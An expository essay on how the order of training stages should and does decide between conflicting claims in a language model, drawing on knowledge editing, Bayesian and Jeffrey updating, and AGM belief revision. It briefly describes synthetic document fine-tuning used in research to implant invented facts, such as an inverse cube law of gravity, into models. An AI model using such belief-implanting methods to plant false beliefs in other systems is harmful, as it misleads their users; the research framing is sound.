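# How training order should and does decide between conflicting beliefs in a language model

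## A contradiction between two stages of training

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Developers train it in stages, starting with a very large and mixed body of writing and moving on to smaller, more selected material. A later stage can contradict what an earlier one taught. This raises the question of what the model ought to believe afterwards, which belongs to the theory of knowledge, and the question of what it does believe, which only experiments can answer.

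In an invented example, a model learns from ordinary web pages during its first stage of training that Mira Okafor heads the Harwick Institute. A year later, its developer trains it further on texts that say Jonas Lind heads the institute. The institute has one head at a time, and none of the texts is dated.

At least four histories could have produced these texts in this order. Lind may have succeeded Okafor. The web pages may have been wrong all along, because one directory listed Okafor, the deputy head, as the head and other sites copied the mistake. Someone who wanted the institute's mail to go to Lind may have lied in the later texts. Or two sources, such as the two halves of a divided board, may disagree, and no outsider yet knows which is right.

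| What happened | Right belief about the head now | Right belief about the earlier period |
|---|---|---|
| Lind succeeded Okafor | Lind | Okafor headed the institute |
| The earlier claim was an error | Lind | Okafor never headed it |
| The later claim is a lie | Okafor | Okafor headed it |
| Two sources disagree | Neither outright; confidence divided by how reliable each source is | Equally open |

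A rule based only on training order must give the same answer for every row of the table, so it will be wrong in some. "Believe the later text" gives the wrong answer for the lie and too confident an answer for the disagreement. Even where Lind is the right name, the rule doesn't settle what to do with the claim about Okafor. The model should keep that claim as formerly true after a succession, but drop it after an error. (Theorists of belief change call the first adjustment an update and the second a revision.) How useful the rule is depends on how common each row is. If most of what developers add later is news and corrections, it will be right more often than not.

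The data often give a model no way to tell the rows apart. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, make this complaint about knowledge editing, which changes a model's weights to replace one fact. Researchers use editing both to update facts that have changed and to correct mistakes, but a typical request gives a prompt and the desired completion, such as "The Space Needle is in" and "London", with no source or supporting evidence. An edit for the Harwick case would pair "The head of the Harwick Institute is" with "Jonas Lind" in all four histories.

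### Weights, gradient steps and stages

*The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026) describes a model as a network of connected nodes in which each connection has a numerical weight. The weights and the network's wiring together determine the output for each input. The network receives text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. During training, an algorithm compares these probabilities with the actual next token, then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Each such shift is called a gradient step. The procedure doesn't label what it changes with a source or date, so the model can get that information only from the wording of the text or from any traces that the order of training leaves in the weights.

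The pretraining run in *Closing the Loop* (2026), a paper on a variant of the usual architecture, took 100,000 steps of about 2.1 million tokens each. A 500-token web page about Okafor would make up roughly 1/4,000 of the text in one such step. According to Hase and colleagues, current editing methods often need no more than 20 to 40 steps, but all of those steps train the model on the one fact.

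Pretraining, the long first stage, produces a base model that continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on a smaller set of data. Developers use it first to teach the form of a conversation from sample exchanges, and then to favour helpful and honest replies, using answers that people have ranked. Some developers add a mid-training stage, on more carefully chosen text, between pretraining and fine-tuning. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of open models in which each stage starts from the previous stage's checkpoint, or saved weights. Before any fine-tuning, some of these models are pretrained on about 22 trillion tokens and then go through four mid-training stages totalling about 1.9 trillion. A real model could therefore receive several reversals about the Harwick Institute, rather than the single one that the invented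 model receives.

The stages differ enormously in size. For SmolLM3, a small open model, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) lists 8 trillion tokens in pretraining, 3.2 trillion in mid-training and 37.5 billion in everything after that, or about a third of one per cent of the total. But the ratio can be very different for a single fact. The web may hold three pages on the Harwick Institute, while a developer who wants to change what the model believes about it can generate thousands. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) did this with invented facts. For each fact, they fine-tuned a model on 40,000 generated documents that treated it as true, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. This technique is called synthetic document fine-tuning.

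### Training order and event order

Training order is the order in which a model receives its training data. Event order is the order in which claims were true, or in which people made them. The two agree when Lind succeeds Okafor and the developer then adds the news to the training data.

Training order and event order need not match. Suppose the later batch is a scanned archive of the institute's newsletters from 2009, when Lind was in charge, and Okafor took over in 2018. Lind then comes last in training order but first in event order, and the model should still believe that Okafor is the current head. Within pretraining, the two orders are usually unrelated because developers shuffle the documents. Event order can also refer to either the date of a claim or the date of what it describes. For example, a history of the institute published in 2026 may report that Lind headed it in 2009.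 Anyone who argues that newer information deserves more trust has to specify which of these kinds of newness they mean.

### What counts as a belief of the model

A model belief is a claim that the model states, confirms when asked, and relies on in further reasoning. In the Harwick case, each of these can be tested separately. The model may name Lind when asked who heads the institute, and it may agree when asked whether Lind heads it. A more demanding test is to request something that depends on the answer, such as a letter inviting the institute's head to a conference, and check whom the model addresses. Another is to argue that Lind is the wrong name and check whether the model keeps its answer.

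Slocum and colleagues found that different tests of whether a model believes a claim can give conflicting results. One of their models had learned from generated documents that gravity follows an inverse cube law. It used that law to solve physics problems, but when asked to criticise a text containing the law, it correctly identified the law as false. Other models, which had received a false claim only as an instruction at the start of the conversation, used the claim in practical tasks but often gave it up when a second model argued against it. If an experimenter had used only one test, the choice of test would have determined whether they concluded that each model believed the claim.

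Belief also comes in degrees. A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1, and Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, propose a way to read it off a model's own probabilities. Ask "Is it the case that *p*?", add up the probability of every reply that assents, *as(p)*, and of every reply that dissents, *ds(p)*, and ignore the rest:

*cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))*

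If a model asked about Okafor gives a probability of 0.45 to assent, 0.15 to dissent and 0.40 to evasions, its credence that Okafor heads the institute is 0.75. The measure captures only what shows in the model's answers, and its proposers exclude models that can lie. Millière and Buckner report a deeper objection from the philosophers Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street, which is that the probability of a word is not obviously the strength of a belief in a proposition. A model can also give a probability near 1 to the reply "Okafor, though I am only 80 per cent sure", in which case its token probabilities differ from its stated confidence.

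### Whether models have beliefs at all

All this assumes that a language model has something we can properly call a "belief". Shanahan (2022) warned in *Talking About Large Language Models* that words such as "knows" and "believes" tempt people to see these systems as more human than they are. This matters for training order because Okafor and Lind contradict each other only if a single believer holds both claims.

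Hase and colleagues ask whether a model is more like an agent, a simulator of many agents, or a database. If it is like an agent, it has one set of beliefs, and holding both claims is a fault in it. If it is like a simulator, it has learned to write as any of the many authors in its training text would, so it may give Okafor when it continues an old press release and Lind when it continues a recent one. Those answers contradict each other no more than two characters in a novel do, and it is unclear whose belief the fine-tuning was supposed to change. If it is like a database, it holds whatever people put in, and an inconsistency is the fault of whoever compiled the data. Hase and colleagues do not choose among the three, but they point out that training on human ratings pushes models towards truthful and non-contradictory answers. This fits an agent better than a simulator or a database,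 though nobody knows how far the effect extends. So when an edited model names Lind in one context and Okafor in another, the editing method may be at fault, the model may be bad at consistency, or it may be imitating different authors.

The simulator view has changed since its early statements in 2022. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes a newer version, in which post-training shapes one default character, the helpful assistant, and the model works mostly by predicting what that character would do. Beckmann and Butlin leave open which entity holds the beliefs, but they count the model as it runs in one conversation and the persona it adopts among the strongest candidates. Which candidate is right matters less for a claim absorbed in training, because every conversation with the same model starts from the same weights.

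Hofweber and co-authors divide the cases by the kind of training. They argue that carrying information is not enough for belief, or snow would have beliefs about the animals whose tracks it holds. Beliefs also have truth as their standard, so a false belief is defective simply because it is false, while imagining oneself to be a head chef is not. The states of a base model are judged instead by how accurately they predict text. If the web contradicts itself about Harwick, a base model that reproduces the contradiction meets that standard, even if it has built an internal picture of the world to predict better. Fine-tuning that rewards truthfulness can make truth the standard for the same states, and norms of coherence then apply. Hofweber and colleagues concede that this step is weak, since human raters reward what they believe to be true, and they are sometimes wrong.

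Credences are coherent when they obey the laws of probability. Suppose a model tuned for truthfulness has credence 0.75 that Okafor heads the institute and 0.60 that Lind does. Only one of them can head it, so the two credences should not add up to more than 1. The Brier score, a standard measure of error, adds the squared differences between each credence and the truth, counted as 1 or 0. The model's credences score 0.42 if Okafor is the head, 0.72 if Lind is, and 0.92 if neither is. Lowering them to 0.575 and 0.425 reduces the error to 0.36, 0.66 and 0.51. The philosopher James Joyce proved in 1998 that for any credences that break the laws of probability, there are others with less error in every case. His argument assumes only that the believer aims at truth.

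Coherence rules out holding both claims with confidence, but it does not determine which one to keep. Norms about how to change one's mind over time might. Hofweber and co-authors argue that these norms do not yet apply to language models, because fine-tuning alters a model from outside and the model does not weigh the new text as evidence. One objection is that training text is a kind of testimony, and people also absorb testimony they never asked for. If Hofweber and co-authors are right, however, the "ought" in the question still applies to the people who train the model, who can ask which final belief their procedure should produce.

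Terms that claim less than "belief" may be enough for that. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, uses "quasi-beliefs", which leaves open whether the model has a mind. Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, uses "belief*". A model has the belief* that Lind heads the institute if it consistently names Lind when asked, uses the claim where it bears on other answers, rarely denies it or professes ignorance, draws the obvious conclusions from it, and remains stable in these respects unless it gets new evidence. In March 2025, Schwitzgebel judged that models met these conditions for common knowledge, such as the capital of France, but not in general.

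Later evidence is more favourable to the models. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave several models 16 differently worded questions and decisions on 500 cases in each of three domains, including kidney disease screening and the party game Werewolf. They inferred a single number, the model's degree of belief, from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. The predictions ranked the held-out answers correctly in roughly 80 to 95 per cent of comparisons for highly capable models, but did much worse for weaker ones. The models were judging uncertain cases described in the prompt rather than recalling stored facts, so the result applies to the Harwick Institute only by analogy. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their numbers and still deny that the models believe anything.

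The sceptic would still face most of the original problem. After the second batch of texts, the model tends to answer "Okafor" or "Lind", more or less consistently across wordings and under challenge, and somebody who writes to the institute on its advice will get the name right or wrong. The charge that the model itself is irrational no longer applies, but each history still has the same correct answer, and the developer still wants the model to give it.

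There are four views on how training order should affect which claim the model ends up believing. The first is that order should make no difference, so the same texts should lead to the same final beliefs whatever stage they appear in. The second is that the latest claim should win, because the point of further training is to change what the model believes. The third is that what a model has already learned deserves protection, so a new answer such as Lind should need strong support to displace it. The fourth is that order should count only as a sign of how recent and how reliable a claim is.

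## The view that order should make no difference

Two detectives who both find a murder weapon in the maid's room and hear that she has an alibi should end up equally suspicious of her, whichever they learn first. Weisberg (2009), in *Commutativity or Holism?*, uses this case to introduce commutativity, the property that the same inputs give the same final beliefs in any order. The argument for it is that people who start with the same opinions and gather the same evidence should reach the same conclusion, since no fact about the maid would explain a difference between the two detectives.

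The argument is, if anything, stronger for a language model. Developers shuffle the pretraining documents, so it is random whether a page that names Okafor as head of the Harwick Institute comes before or after one that names Lind. If the final belief depended on that order, two models trained on the same texts could name different heads, and either would be right only by luck. Developers choose the order of the later stages, but often for reasons unrelated to the institute. For example, a batch of newsletters may come last because the licence took a year to negotiate.

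Order can still be evidence itself. Weisberg gives the example of a traffic light that looks red and then green. A driver who sees this should expect something different at the junction from a driver who sees green and then red, because the order shows which colour the light is now. Weisberg therefore asks only for a weak form of commutativity, on which order should make no difference in some cases and to some conclusions. Dated texts avoid this difficulty. "Okafor was head in March 2025" and "Lind was head in June 2026" do not contradict each other, and a reader can learn them in either order. So someone who holds that order should make no difference can count the dates as evidence and ignore when each text arrived, since in a world that isn't changing, the latest text to arrive is no more likely to be right.

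### Bayes' rule in odds form

Suppose that either Lind or Okafor heads the institute, and nobody else could. The odds on Lind are the probability that Lind is the head divided by the probability that Okafor is. A credence of 0.5 in Lind is the same as odds of 1, and a credence of 0.8 is the same as odds of 4. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for learning from evidence, multiplies the odds by a factor for each new text:

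*new odds on Lind = old odds on Lind × P(text | Lind is head) / P(text | Okafor is head)*

The factor is above 1 if the text is more likely to appear when Lind is the head. Suppose a newsletter naming Lind has a factor of 6, a web page naming Okafor has a factor of 1/3, and two readers start with even odds. One sees the newsletter first and moves to odds of 6, a credence of about 0.86, and the web page then lowers the odds to 2. The other sees the web page first and drops to odds of 1/3, a credence of 0.25, and the newsletter then raises the odds to 2. Both finish with a credence of about 0.67, because 6 × 1/3 equals 1/3 × 6.

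The factor for the second text has to account for what the reader learned from the first. If two web pages name Okafor and one was copied from the other, whichever page the reader sees first has a factor of 1/3. The other has a factor of 1, because a reader who knows about the copying learns nothing more from it. Each page's factor depends on its position, but the product of the two is the same in either order. It is the probability of the pair of texts if Lind is the head, divided by the probability of the pair if Okafor is.

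A learner that applied 1/3 twice would reach odds of 1/9 in either order, so it would satisfy commutativity and still be far too confident. It is easy to make the same mistake, counting the same evidence repeatedly, with synthetic documents. The 40,000 texts that Slocum and colleagues generated for each invented fact all result from one decision by the experimenters, so together they provide little more evidence than a single text.

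### Uncertain evidence and Jeffrey's rule

The standard form of Bayes' rule, which philosophers call conditionalization, assumes that a learner becomes certain of some evidence, but experience often doesn't provide that certainty. *How to Learn from Theory-Dependent Evidence* (Gallow, 2014) gives an example from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, in which someone glimpses a patch of colour in poor light and comes to think it twice as likely to be green as blue, without becoming certain of anything.

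Jeffrey's rule, from 1965, covers such cases. If experience changes the credence in a claim *E* to a new value *x*, the credence in any other claim *H* becomes

*new P(H) = P(H | E) × x + P(H | not E) × (1 − x)*

Let *E* be the claim that Lind heads the institute, and *H* the claim that the institute will move to another city. Suppose the probability of the move is 0.7 if Lind is the head and 0.2 if Okafor is. With a credence of 0.5 in *E*, the credence in *H* is 0.45. If something raises the credence in *E* to 0.8, the credence in *H* rises to 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.60.

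But the rule does not commute if its inputs are new credences. Suppose the credence in Lind starts at 0.5, and one input sets it to 0.8 and the next sets it to 0.3. The credence in Lind ends at 0.3 and the credence in the move at 0.35. If the inputs are reversed, they end at 0.8 and 0.60. In both cases, only the last input affects the final credences.

In 1978 the philosopher Hartry Field proposed a repair, which *Jeffrey Pooling* (Pettigrew and Weisberg, 2025) restates in a simple form. Each experience multiplies the odds by a factor instead of setting a new credence. Jeffrey's rule then updates other beliefs as before. Going from 0.5 to 0.8 multiplies the odds by 4, and going from 0.5 to 0.3 multiplies them by 3/7. Starting from 0.5, applying both factors in either order gives odds of 12/7, a credence of about 0.63.

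Averaging doesn't solve the problem, because averaging with each source in turn gives the later source more weight, as the middle row of this table shows. Pettigrew and Weisberg discuss a reader who is 40 per cent confident that a candidate will win and then finds an equally well-informed columnist who is 80 per cent confident. Averaging gives 60 per cent, while multiplying the odds gives about 73 per cent.

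| Rule, starting from a credence of 0.5 | 0.8 first, then 0.3 | 0.3 first, then 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Set the credence to the new value | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Split the difference with the new value | 0.475 | 0.60 |
| Multiply the odds by 4 or 3/7 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

(An average can be made free of order by shrinking the steps: a weight of 1/2 for the first new value and 1/3 for the second gives 0.53 both ways.)

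A knowledge edit that trains a model until "Jonas Lind" has a probability of 0.95 belongs in the top row, because it sets the final credence regardless of the earlier one. The edit multiplies the odds on Lind by 19 if the model starts at 0.5, and by 171 if it starts at 0.1. If the model is already at 0.95, the edit does nothing, even if the developer is making it because a second, independent source has confirmed that Lind is the head. If the next edit sets Okafor to 0.95, all the earlier support for Lind is lost. To make edits that commute, a developer would have to decide how strongly the new evidence favours Lind and change the odds by that amount. A typical editing request doesn't include the information needed to decide this.

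### Whether Jeffrey's rule is at fault

Some philosophers took the failure to commute as a reason to reject Jeffrey's rule. Lange (2000), in *Is Jeffrey Conditionalization Defective By Virtue of Being Non-Commutative?*, replied that swapping two credences is not the same as swapping two experiences. Weisberg explains the point with a jellybean in dim light. A first glance raises the credence that it is red from 0.1 to 0.8, and a second raises it to 0.9. These glances multiply the odds of red by 36 and 2.25. If the numbers are swapped, so that the credence goes from 0.1 to 0.9 and then falls to 0.8, they can't be the same two glances, because the first now multiplies the odds by 81 and the second lowers them. If the two original glances came in the opposite order, the credence would go from 0.1 to 0.2 and then to 0.9, the same end point as before.

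According to Wagner's *Postscript to Richard Jeffrey's Conditioning, Kinematics, and Exchangeability* (2021), the philosopher Rudolf Carnap pointed out in letters to Jeffrey in the late 1950s that a new credence reflects all the evidence, old and new, so it cannot represent what the latest experience contributed. Wagner's *Probability Kinematics and Commutativity* (2002) shows that two applications of Jeffrey's rule give the same result in either order if each experience multiplies the odds by the same factor whichever comes first. Apart from some special cases, this condition is also necessary. Petersen's *Comments on Carl Wagner's Jeffrey Conditioning and External Bayesianity* (2008) applies the same principle to different learners. When two people learn the same thing, it should change their odds by the same factor. A text that multiplies the odds by 4 should therefore raise one model's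 credence from 0.5 to 0.8 and another's from 0.1 to only 0.31.

The factor has to multiply the odds. Jeffrey tried applying it to the probabilities, but doubling a credence of 0.6 gives 1.2, and a probability can't exceed 1. Wagner reports that Jeffrey later noticed the mistake and corrected it by rescaling the results to add up to 1, though Jeffrey never discussed it in print.

Field's own version also had a flaw, because he attached the factor to the physical stimulus. Daniel Garber objected in 1980 that a person could then become almost certain by looking at the same thing repeatedly. With a factor of 4 for each look, the credence rises from 0.5 to 0.8, then 0.94, then 0.98, even though the later looks may reveal nothing new. Wagner instead attaches the factor to what the person learns, so a look that teaches the person nothing has a factor of 1. The objection still applies to any training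 procedure that makes a model more confident in a claim each time it trains on the same page.

Cassell (2019), in *Commutativity, Normativity, and Holism*, argues that Lange's defence answers one objection to Jeffrey's rule but raises another. If the credences fed into the rule need not commute because they do not correspond to experiences, then they are the wrong kind of input, a defect that ordinary conditionalization does not have. Cassell is right about the rule as Jeffrey stated it, since a credence of 0.8 does not separate the new evidence from the old. The objection has much less force against odds factors, which do separate them. Lange and Wagner therefore show that the jellybean is no counterexample to commutativity, but they do not show that setting credences to a target is a good way to represent evidence, so a developer who uses targets cannot rely on their defence.

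Commutativity alone does not determine how a learner should combine opinions, because a learner that never changes its mind also ends with the same beliefs in any order. Pettigrew and Weisberg add four conditions. When the source has no opinion either way, a higher starting credence should give a higher result. Two people at 0.5 should stay at 0.5. Small changes in the starting credence should not cause sudden jumps in the result. Swapping the two people's opinions should not change the result. They prove that multiplying the odds is the only rule that meets all four conditions and always commutes when Jeffrey's rule carries the change over to other beliefs.

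The last condition makes sense only if both parties are equally competent and well informed, which a developer can rarely assume about a newsletter and a web page. The rule also gives no answer when one party is certain that Lind is the head and the other is certain that he is not. Pettigrew and Weisberg also think that order sometimes matters. They imagine a pundit who gives a serious opinion if consulted first but takes offence and says wild things if consulted second, so the order changes the evidence.

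### Commutativity and unreliable sources

Weisberg's own objection is that commutativity seems to conflict with holism, which is also a reasonable demand. Holism is the view that how much evidence supports a claim should depend on background beliefs, such as whether the source is reliable. In Weisberg's example, someone sees a jellybean that looks red, and their credence that it is red rises from 0.1 to 0.9. They then notice that the lamps are tinted red. Their credence should fall back to 0.1, and it should also end there if they notice the lamps first.

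Jeffrey's rule can't deliver this if the experience changes only the credence that the jellybean is red. The rule leaves all probabilities conditional on that claim as they were, a feature known as rigidity. Before the person looks, the colour of the lamps has no bearing on the colour of the jellybean:

*P(tinted | red) = P(tinted)*

Rigidity keeps this equation true after the look, so neither redness nor tinted lamps makes the other more or less likely. Noticing the lamps therefore leaves the credence at 0.9. For the order to make no difference, the credence must also end at 0.9 when the person notices the lamps first. Wagner's theorem requires the red appearance to multiply the odds by 81 in both orders, even for someone who already knows that the lamps make everything look red.

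The same thing could happen to a model that is fine-tuned on a newsletter that names Lind, and later on a report that the newsletter was forged. If the first fine-tuning raised the model's credence in Lind without linking that credence to the newsletter, the report gives the model no reason to lower it.

Several replies to Weisberg accept the mathematics but reject how he set up the problem. Wagner (2011), in *Is conditioning really incompatible with holism?*, argues that Weisberg applies Jeffrey's rule to a set of possibilities for which rigidity plainly fails. Lange (2024), in *Jeffrey Conditionalization Permits Undermining*, also bases his answer on choosing the right set of possibilities. *Holistic Conditionalization and Underminable Perceptual Learning* works out one such set, in which each possibility combines a claim about the world with a claim about the source.

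The forged newsletter example has four combinations of who the head is and whether the newsletter is genuine. Suppose that Lind and Okafor are equally likely to be the head and that the newsletter has a 0.9 chance of being genuine. A genuine newsletter names the real head, and a forged one is equally likely to name either person.

| Possibility | Credence before | Chance that the newsletter names Lind | Credence after it names Lind |
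|---|---|---|---|
| Lind is head, newsletter genuine | 0.45 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Lind is head, newsletter forged | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Okafor is head, newsletter genuine | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| Okafor is head, newsletter forged | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.05 |

Reading the newsletter raises the credence in Lind to 0.95. If the reader then learns that it is a forgery, only the second and fourth rows remain, and the credence returns to 0.5. A reader who learns of the forgery first stays at 0.5. The final credence is the same in either order, and the forged newsletter rightly has no effect on it, so the two demands are compatible in this case. The reader can meet both because the calculation includes the source as well as the claim.

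Gallow proposes a different rule that produces the same numbers. The learner divides their credence between two background theories, "genuine" and "forged", and treats the newsletter as proof if it is genuine and as no evidence if it is forged. This gives a credence of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.95, which returns to 0.5 if the learner later finds out about the forgery. In its basic form, the rule never changes the credence in the background theories. But a newsletter that named a very unlikely person as head should make a reader suspect a forgery, so Gallow adds a correction for such cases.

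Gallow's rule can give different results when the same pieces of evidence are applied in a different order. He fixes this by having the learner keep their initial credences and all their evidence, and recalculate from them each time. A trained model has no separate copy of either, because both have gone into the weights. The closest a developer can come is to keep the texts and train a new model on all of them together, which is far more expensive than editing the existing one.

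Gallow also doubts that adding possibilities can ever solve the problem completely. Someone might allow for tinted lamps by treating "the jellybean looks red" as the evidence, but they could then learn that a drug has made them a poor judge of how things look, and each further fix is open to a new doubt. On the other side, *Holistic Conditionalization and Underminable Perceptual Learning* admits that in its own solution, much of what matters about unreliable evidence has to be settled before Jeffrey's rule applies. Weisberg has therefore shown that no learner can have both commutativity and sensitivity to the source if it records only how strongly it believes each claim. His result leaves open whether the two conflict for a learner that also records why it believes each claim, although no finite record will cover every possible reason for doubt.

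### Beliefs without degrees

Some theories of belief change don't use credences, so a person either believes a claim or doesn't. Many of these theories adopt the success postulate, the rule that new information is always accepted, so when two messages conflict, the person ends up believing the later one. Schwind and Konieczny (2020), in *Non-Prioritized Iterated Revision*, drop this rule for cases where later messages are no more reliable than earlier ones. They replace it with a commutativity postulate, which requires that a person starting from a given state of belief reach beliefs with the same content whatever order the messages arrive in.

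Schwind and Konieczny give the example of Yuko, who asks ten friends about two products. Agathe recommends the first product and Betty the second. Charlie and five others then advise against both, and finally two friends recommend both. Under the success postulate, Yuko would believe that both products are good, because the last message was favourable. Schwind and Konieczny also test three existing rules that give new messages less weight, so that a claim becomes only a little more plausible each time it arrives. Under each of these rules, the last two replies are still enough to change Yuko's mind, and they would be enough even if a hundred friends had advised against the products instead of six.

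Schwind and Konieczny get rules that commute from belief merging, a method for combining the beliefs of a group. In the simplest version, Yuko counts how many messages each possible state of affairs would contradict and believes the one that contradicts the fewest. "Both are good" contradicts six messages, "neither is good" contradicts four, and each state in which only one product is good contradicts nine. Yuko therefore believes that neither product is good, whatever order the messages arrive in.

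Other commutative rules give different answers. One counts the products on which each state differs from each message, squares each count, and adds up the squares for each state. By this measure, the best states are those in which exactly one product is good, although eight of the ten friends said otherwise. In a case like Yuko's, a good rule should give the same answer whatever the order, but this does not guarantee that the resulting belief is true.

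Schwind and Konieczny also show that a learner needs to remember more than which claim it finds more plausible. Suppose one person has heard a product recommended once and another has heard it recommended five times, so both rank "good" above "bad". Each then hears one negative opinion. The first person should now be undecided, and the second should still think the product is good. A ranking alone can't distinguish these two cases, so a learner also needs a record of how strong the support was, such as a running count.

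A language model's probabilities could play this role, provided that training does not overwrite them. If an edit sets the probability of "Jonas Lind" to 0.95 whether it follows one newsletter or five independent ones, that number does not reflect the difference in evidence, and a later text about Okafor cannot have the right effect in both cases.

Counting messages equally is appropriate only when the sources are equally reliable and did not copy one another. Schwind and Konieczny recommend commutative rules for everyday cases like Yuko's. They think rules that favour the latest information are more suitable for the growth of scientific theories and for school science lessons.

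## The view that the latest claim should win

A developer who fine-tunes a model on texts naming Jonas Lind usually wants the model to name Lind afterwards instead of Mira Okafor. The best-known theory of belief change similarly assumes that an agent should accept new information. Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published the theory in 1985, and philosophers call it AGM after their initials. Alchourrón and Makinson had earlier studied changes in legal codes, where a new statute normally overrides an old one.

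AGM represents what an agent believes as a set of sentences, called a belief set, rather than with credences. The set includes everything that follows logically from its members, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) explains. If it contains "Lind heads the Harwick Institute" and "the head of the Harwick Institute lives in Bergen", it also contains "Lind lives in Bergen". No real agent draws every such conclusion, so the philosopher Isaac Levi suggested reading a belief set as what the agent is committed to believing.

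There are three kinds of change in AGM. Expansion adds a sentence and removes nothing. Contraction removes a sentence, together with enough others that it no longer follows from what remains. Revision adds a sentence while keeping the set consistent. To revise a belief set *K* by a new sentence *p*, the agent first gives up "not *p*" and then adds *p*:

*K ∗ p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p*

The success postulate requires the revised set to contain *p*, whatever *K* contained before. Other postulates require the revised set to be consistent unless *p* contradicts itself. If *p* conflicts with nothing in *K*, the agent simply adds it. When there is a conflict, the postulates don't determine which older belief the agent must drop. Suppose an agent believes that Okafor is the head and that the institute has only one head, and then learns that Lind is the head. The agent could drop either the belief about Okafor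 or the belief that there is only one head.

The success postulate is a rule for one input, but when applied to a sequence it gives the last input priority, as it did with the replies from Yuko's friends. It guaranteed each message a place in the belief set when that message arrived, but by the end only the last message was still guaranteed a place.

Nothing in AGM implies that later sources are more reliable. One defence of the success postulate is that an "input" is by definition something the agent has already judged worth accepting. But the agent had judged the earlier inputs worth accepting too, and this defence gives no reason why a later contradictory input should cancel that judgement. The encyclopedia calls success the most controversial of the basic postulates, and it does not hold in some theories of belief change.

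### Corrections and changes in the world

The case for the later claim is much better if the world changed between the two claims. In 1992 the computer scientists Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon argued that agents should handle such changes differently from corrections. *On the logic of theory change iteration of KM-update* (Fermé and Gonçalves, 2023) illustrates the difference with an agent who knows that there is either a book or a magazine on a table, but not both. If the agent hears that there is a book on the table, it has learned more about an unchanged world and should conclude that there is no magazine, which is called revision. If it hears that somebody has since put a book on the table, it should make what is called an update, and accept that the magazine may still be there.

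The two operations work differently on possible worlds, which are complete descriptions of how things might be. For revision, the agent ranks all the worlds in one order of plausibility and moves to the most plausible worlds in which the new claim is true. For update, the agent takes each world that might be the actual one and asks what that world would be like if the claim became true and as little else as possible changed:

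*revision: the most plausible p-worlds*

*update: for each world w that the agent thinks possible, the p-worlds nearest to w*

(A *p*-world is a world in which *p* is true.) In the example, the agent starts with two worlds, "book only" and "magazine only". Revision keeps "book only" and discards "magazine only". Update leaves "book only" alone and turns "magazine only" into "book and magazine", so the agent is sure of the book and undecided about the magazine. Update never discards a starting world as mistaken, so an agent that treated every message as news of a change could not correct its errors.

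If Lind succeeded Okafor, the agent can prefer the later claim without trusting its source more. Katsuno and Mendelzon suggested attaching a time to each sentence, so that the earlier claim is kept as a description of the past.

But this argument favours the claim about the most recent events, so it supports Okafor when the later batch is the 2009 archive. If a text is undated, the agent also has to guess whether it reports a change or a correction before choosing between the two operations.

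### Darwiche and Pearl's postulates

AGM determines what an agent believes after one input, but puts few constraints on how the agent should respond to the next. The agent's current beliefs depend only on the worlds it ranks most plausible, while its response to a surprise depends on how it ranks the rest. The AGM postulates allow almost any new ranking after an input. They even allow what the philosopher Hans Rott calls amnesic revision, in which the agent forgets all its beliefs whenever an input conflicts with any of them.

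In 1997 the computer scientists Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl proposed that revision should act on an epistemic state, which includes the ranking as well as the beliefs. They added four postulates for an agent that receives one input and then another:

1. If the later input implies the earlier one, the final beliefs are the same as if only the later one had arrived.
2. If the later input contradicts the earlier one, the final beliefs are again the same as if only the later one had arrived.
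3. If the later input alone would have led the agent to believe the earlier one, the agent believes the earlier one after receiving both.
4. If the later input alone would not have led the agent to reject the earlier one, the agent does not reject it after receiving both.

Booth and Meyer's *Admissible and Restrained Revision* (2006) also gives the postulates as conditions on the ranking. When an agent learns *p*, the order among the *p*-worlds and the order among the worlds where *p* is false must both stay the same. A *p*-world that was level with or ahead of a world where *p* is false must not fall behind it.

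The second postulate protects older beliefs, although it may seem only to let the agent forget. Suppose an agent believes that Okafor heads the institute and that the institute is in Bergen. It then hears that Okafor is not the head and that the institute is in Bergen, and finally that Okafor is the head. An amnesic agent would believe only the last message and have no view about where the institute is. The second postulate requires the agent to believe what it would have believed without the first message, including that the institute is in Bergen. This is the right result if the first message was a lie and the last one exposed it.

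When the world changes, however, a later report doesn't cancel an earlier one in this way. If a table falls over and breaks the vase on it, somebody can set the table upright again. "The table is upright" then contradicts "the table has fallen over", but the vase is still broken. Guan, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *An Investigation of Darwiche and Pearl's Postulates for Iterated Belief Update*, proved that each of the first two postulates, when adapted to belief update, is inconsistent with Katsuno and Mendelzon's own postulates. The rules for repeatedly correcting beliefs therefore can't simply be reused for tracking a changing world, even though the case for preferring the latest claim is strongest there.

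### Natural, restrained and lexicographic revision

Darwiche and Pearl's postulates still leave room for very different ways of reordering the worlds. Three rules have received much of the attention:

- *Natural revision*, which Craig Boutilier proposed in the 1990s, moves the most plausible *p*-worlds to the front and leaves the rest of the order alone.
- *Restrained revision*, from Booth and Meyer, does the same and also breaks ties. Where a *p*-world and a world in which *p* is false were equally plausible, the *p*-world moves ahead.
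- *Lexicographic revision*, from Abhaya Nayak, moves every *p*-world ahead of every world in which *p* is false, and keeps the old order within each group.

As an example, let *p* be the claim that the Harwick Institute will open a library and *q* the claim that it will open a laboratory. An agent at first thinks the institute will open neither, and finds the other three possibilities equally plausible. The agent hears that there will be a library, then that there will be a laboratory, and then that there isn't enough money for both.

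| Latest input | Order under natural and restrained revision | Order under lexicographic revision |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | neither; then *p* only, *q* only and both, tied | neither; then *p* only, *q* only and both, tied |
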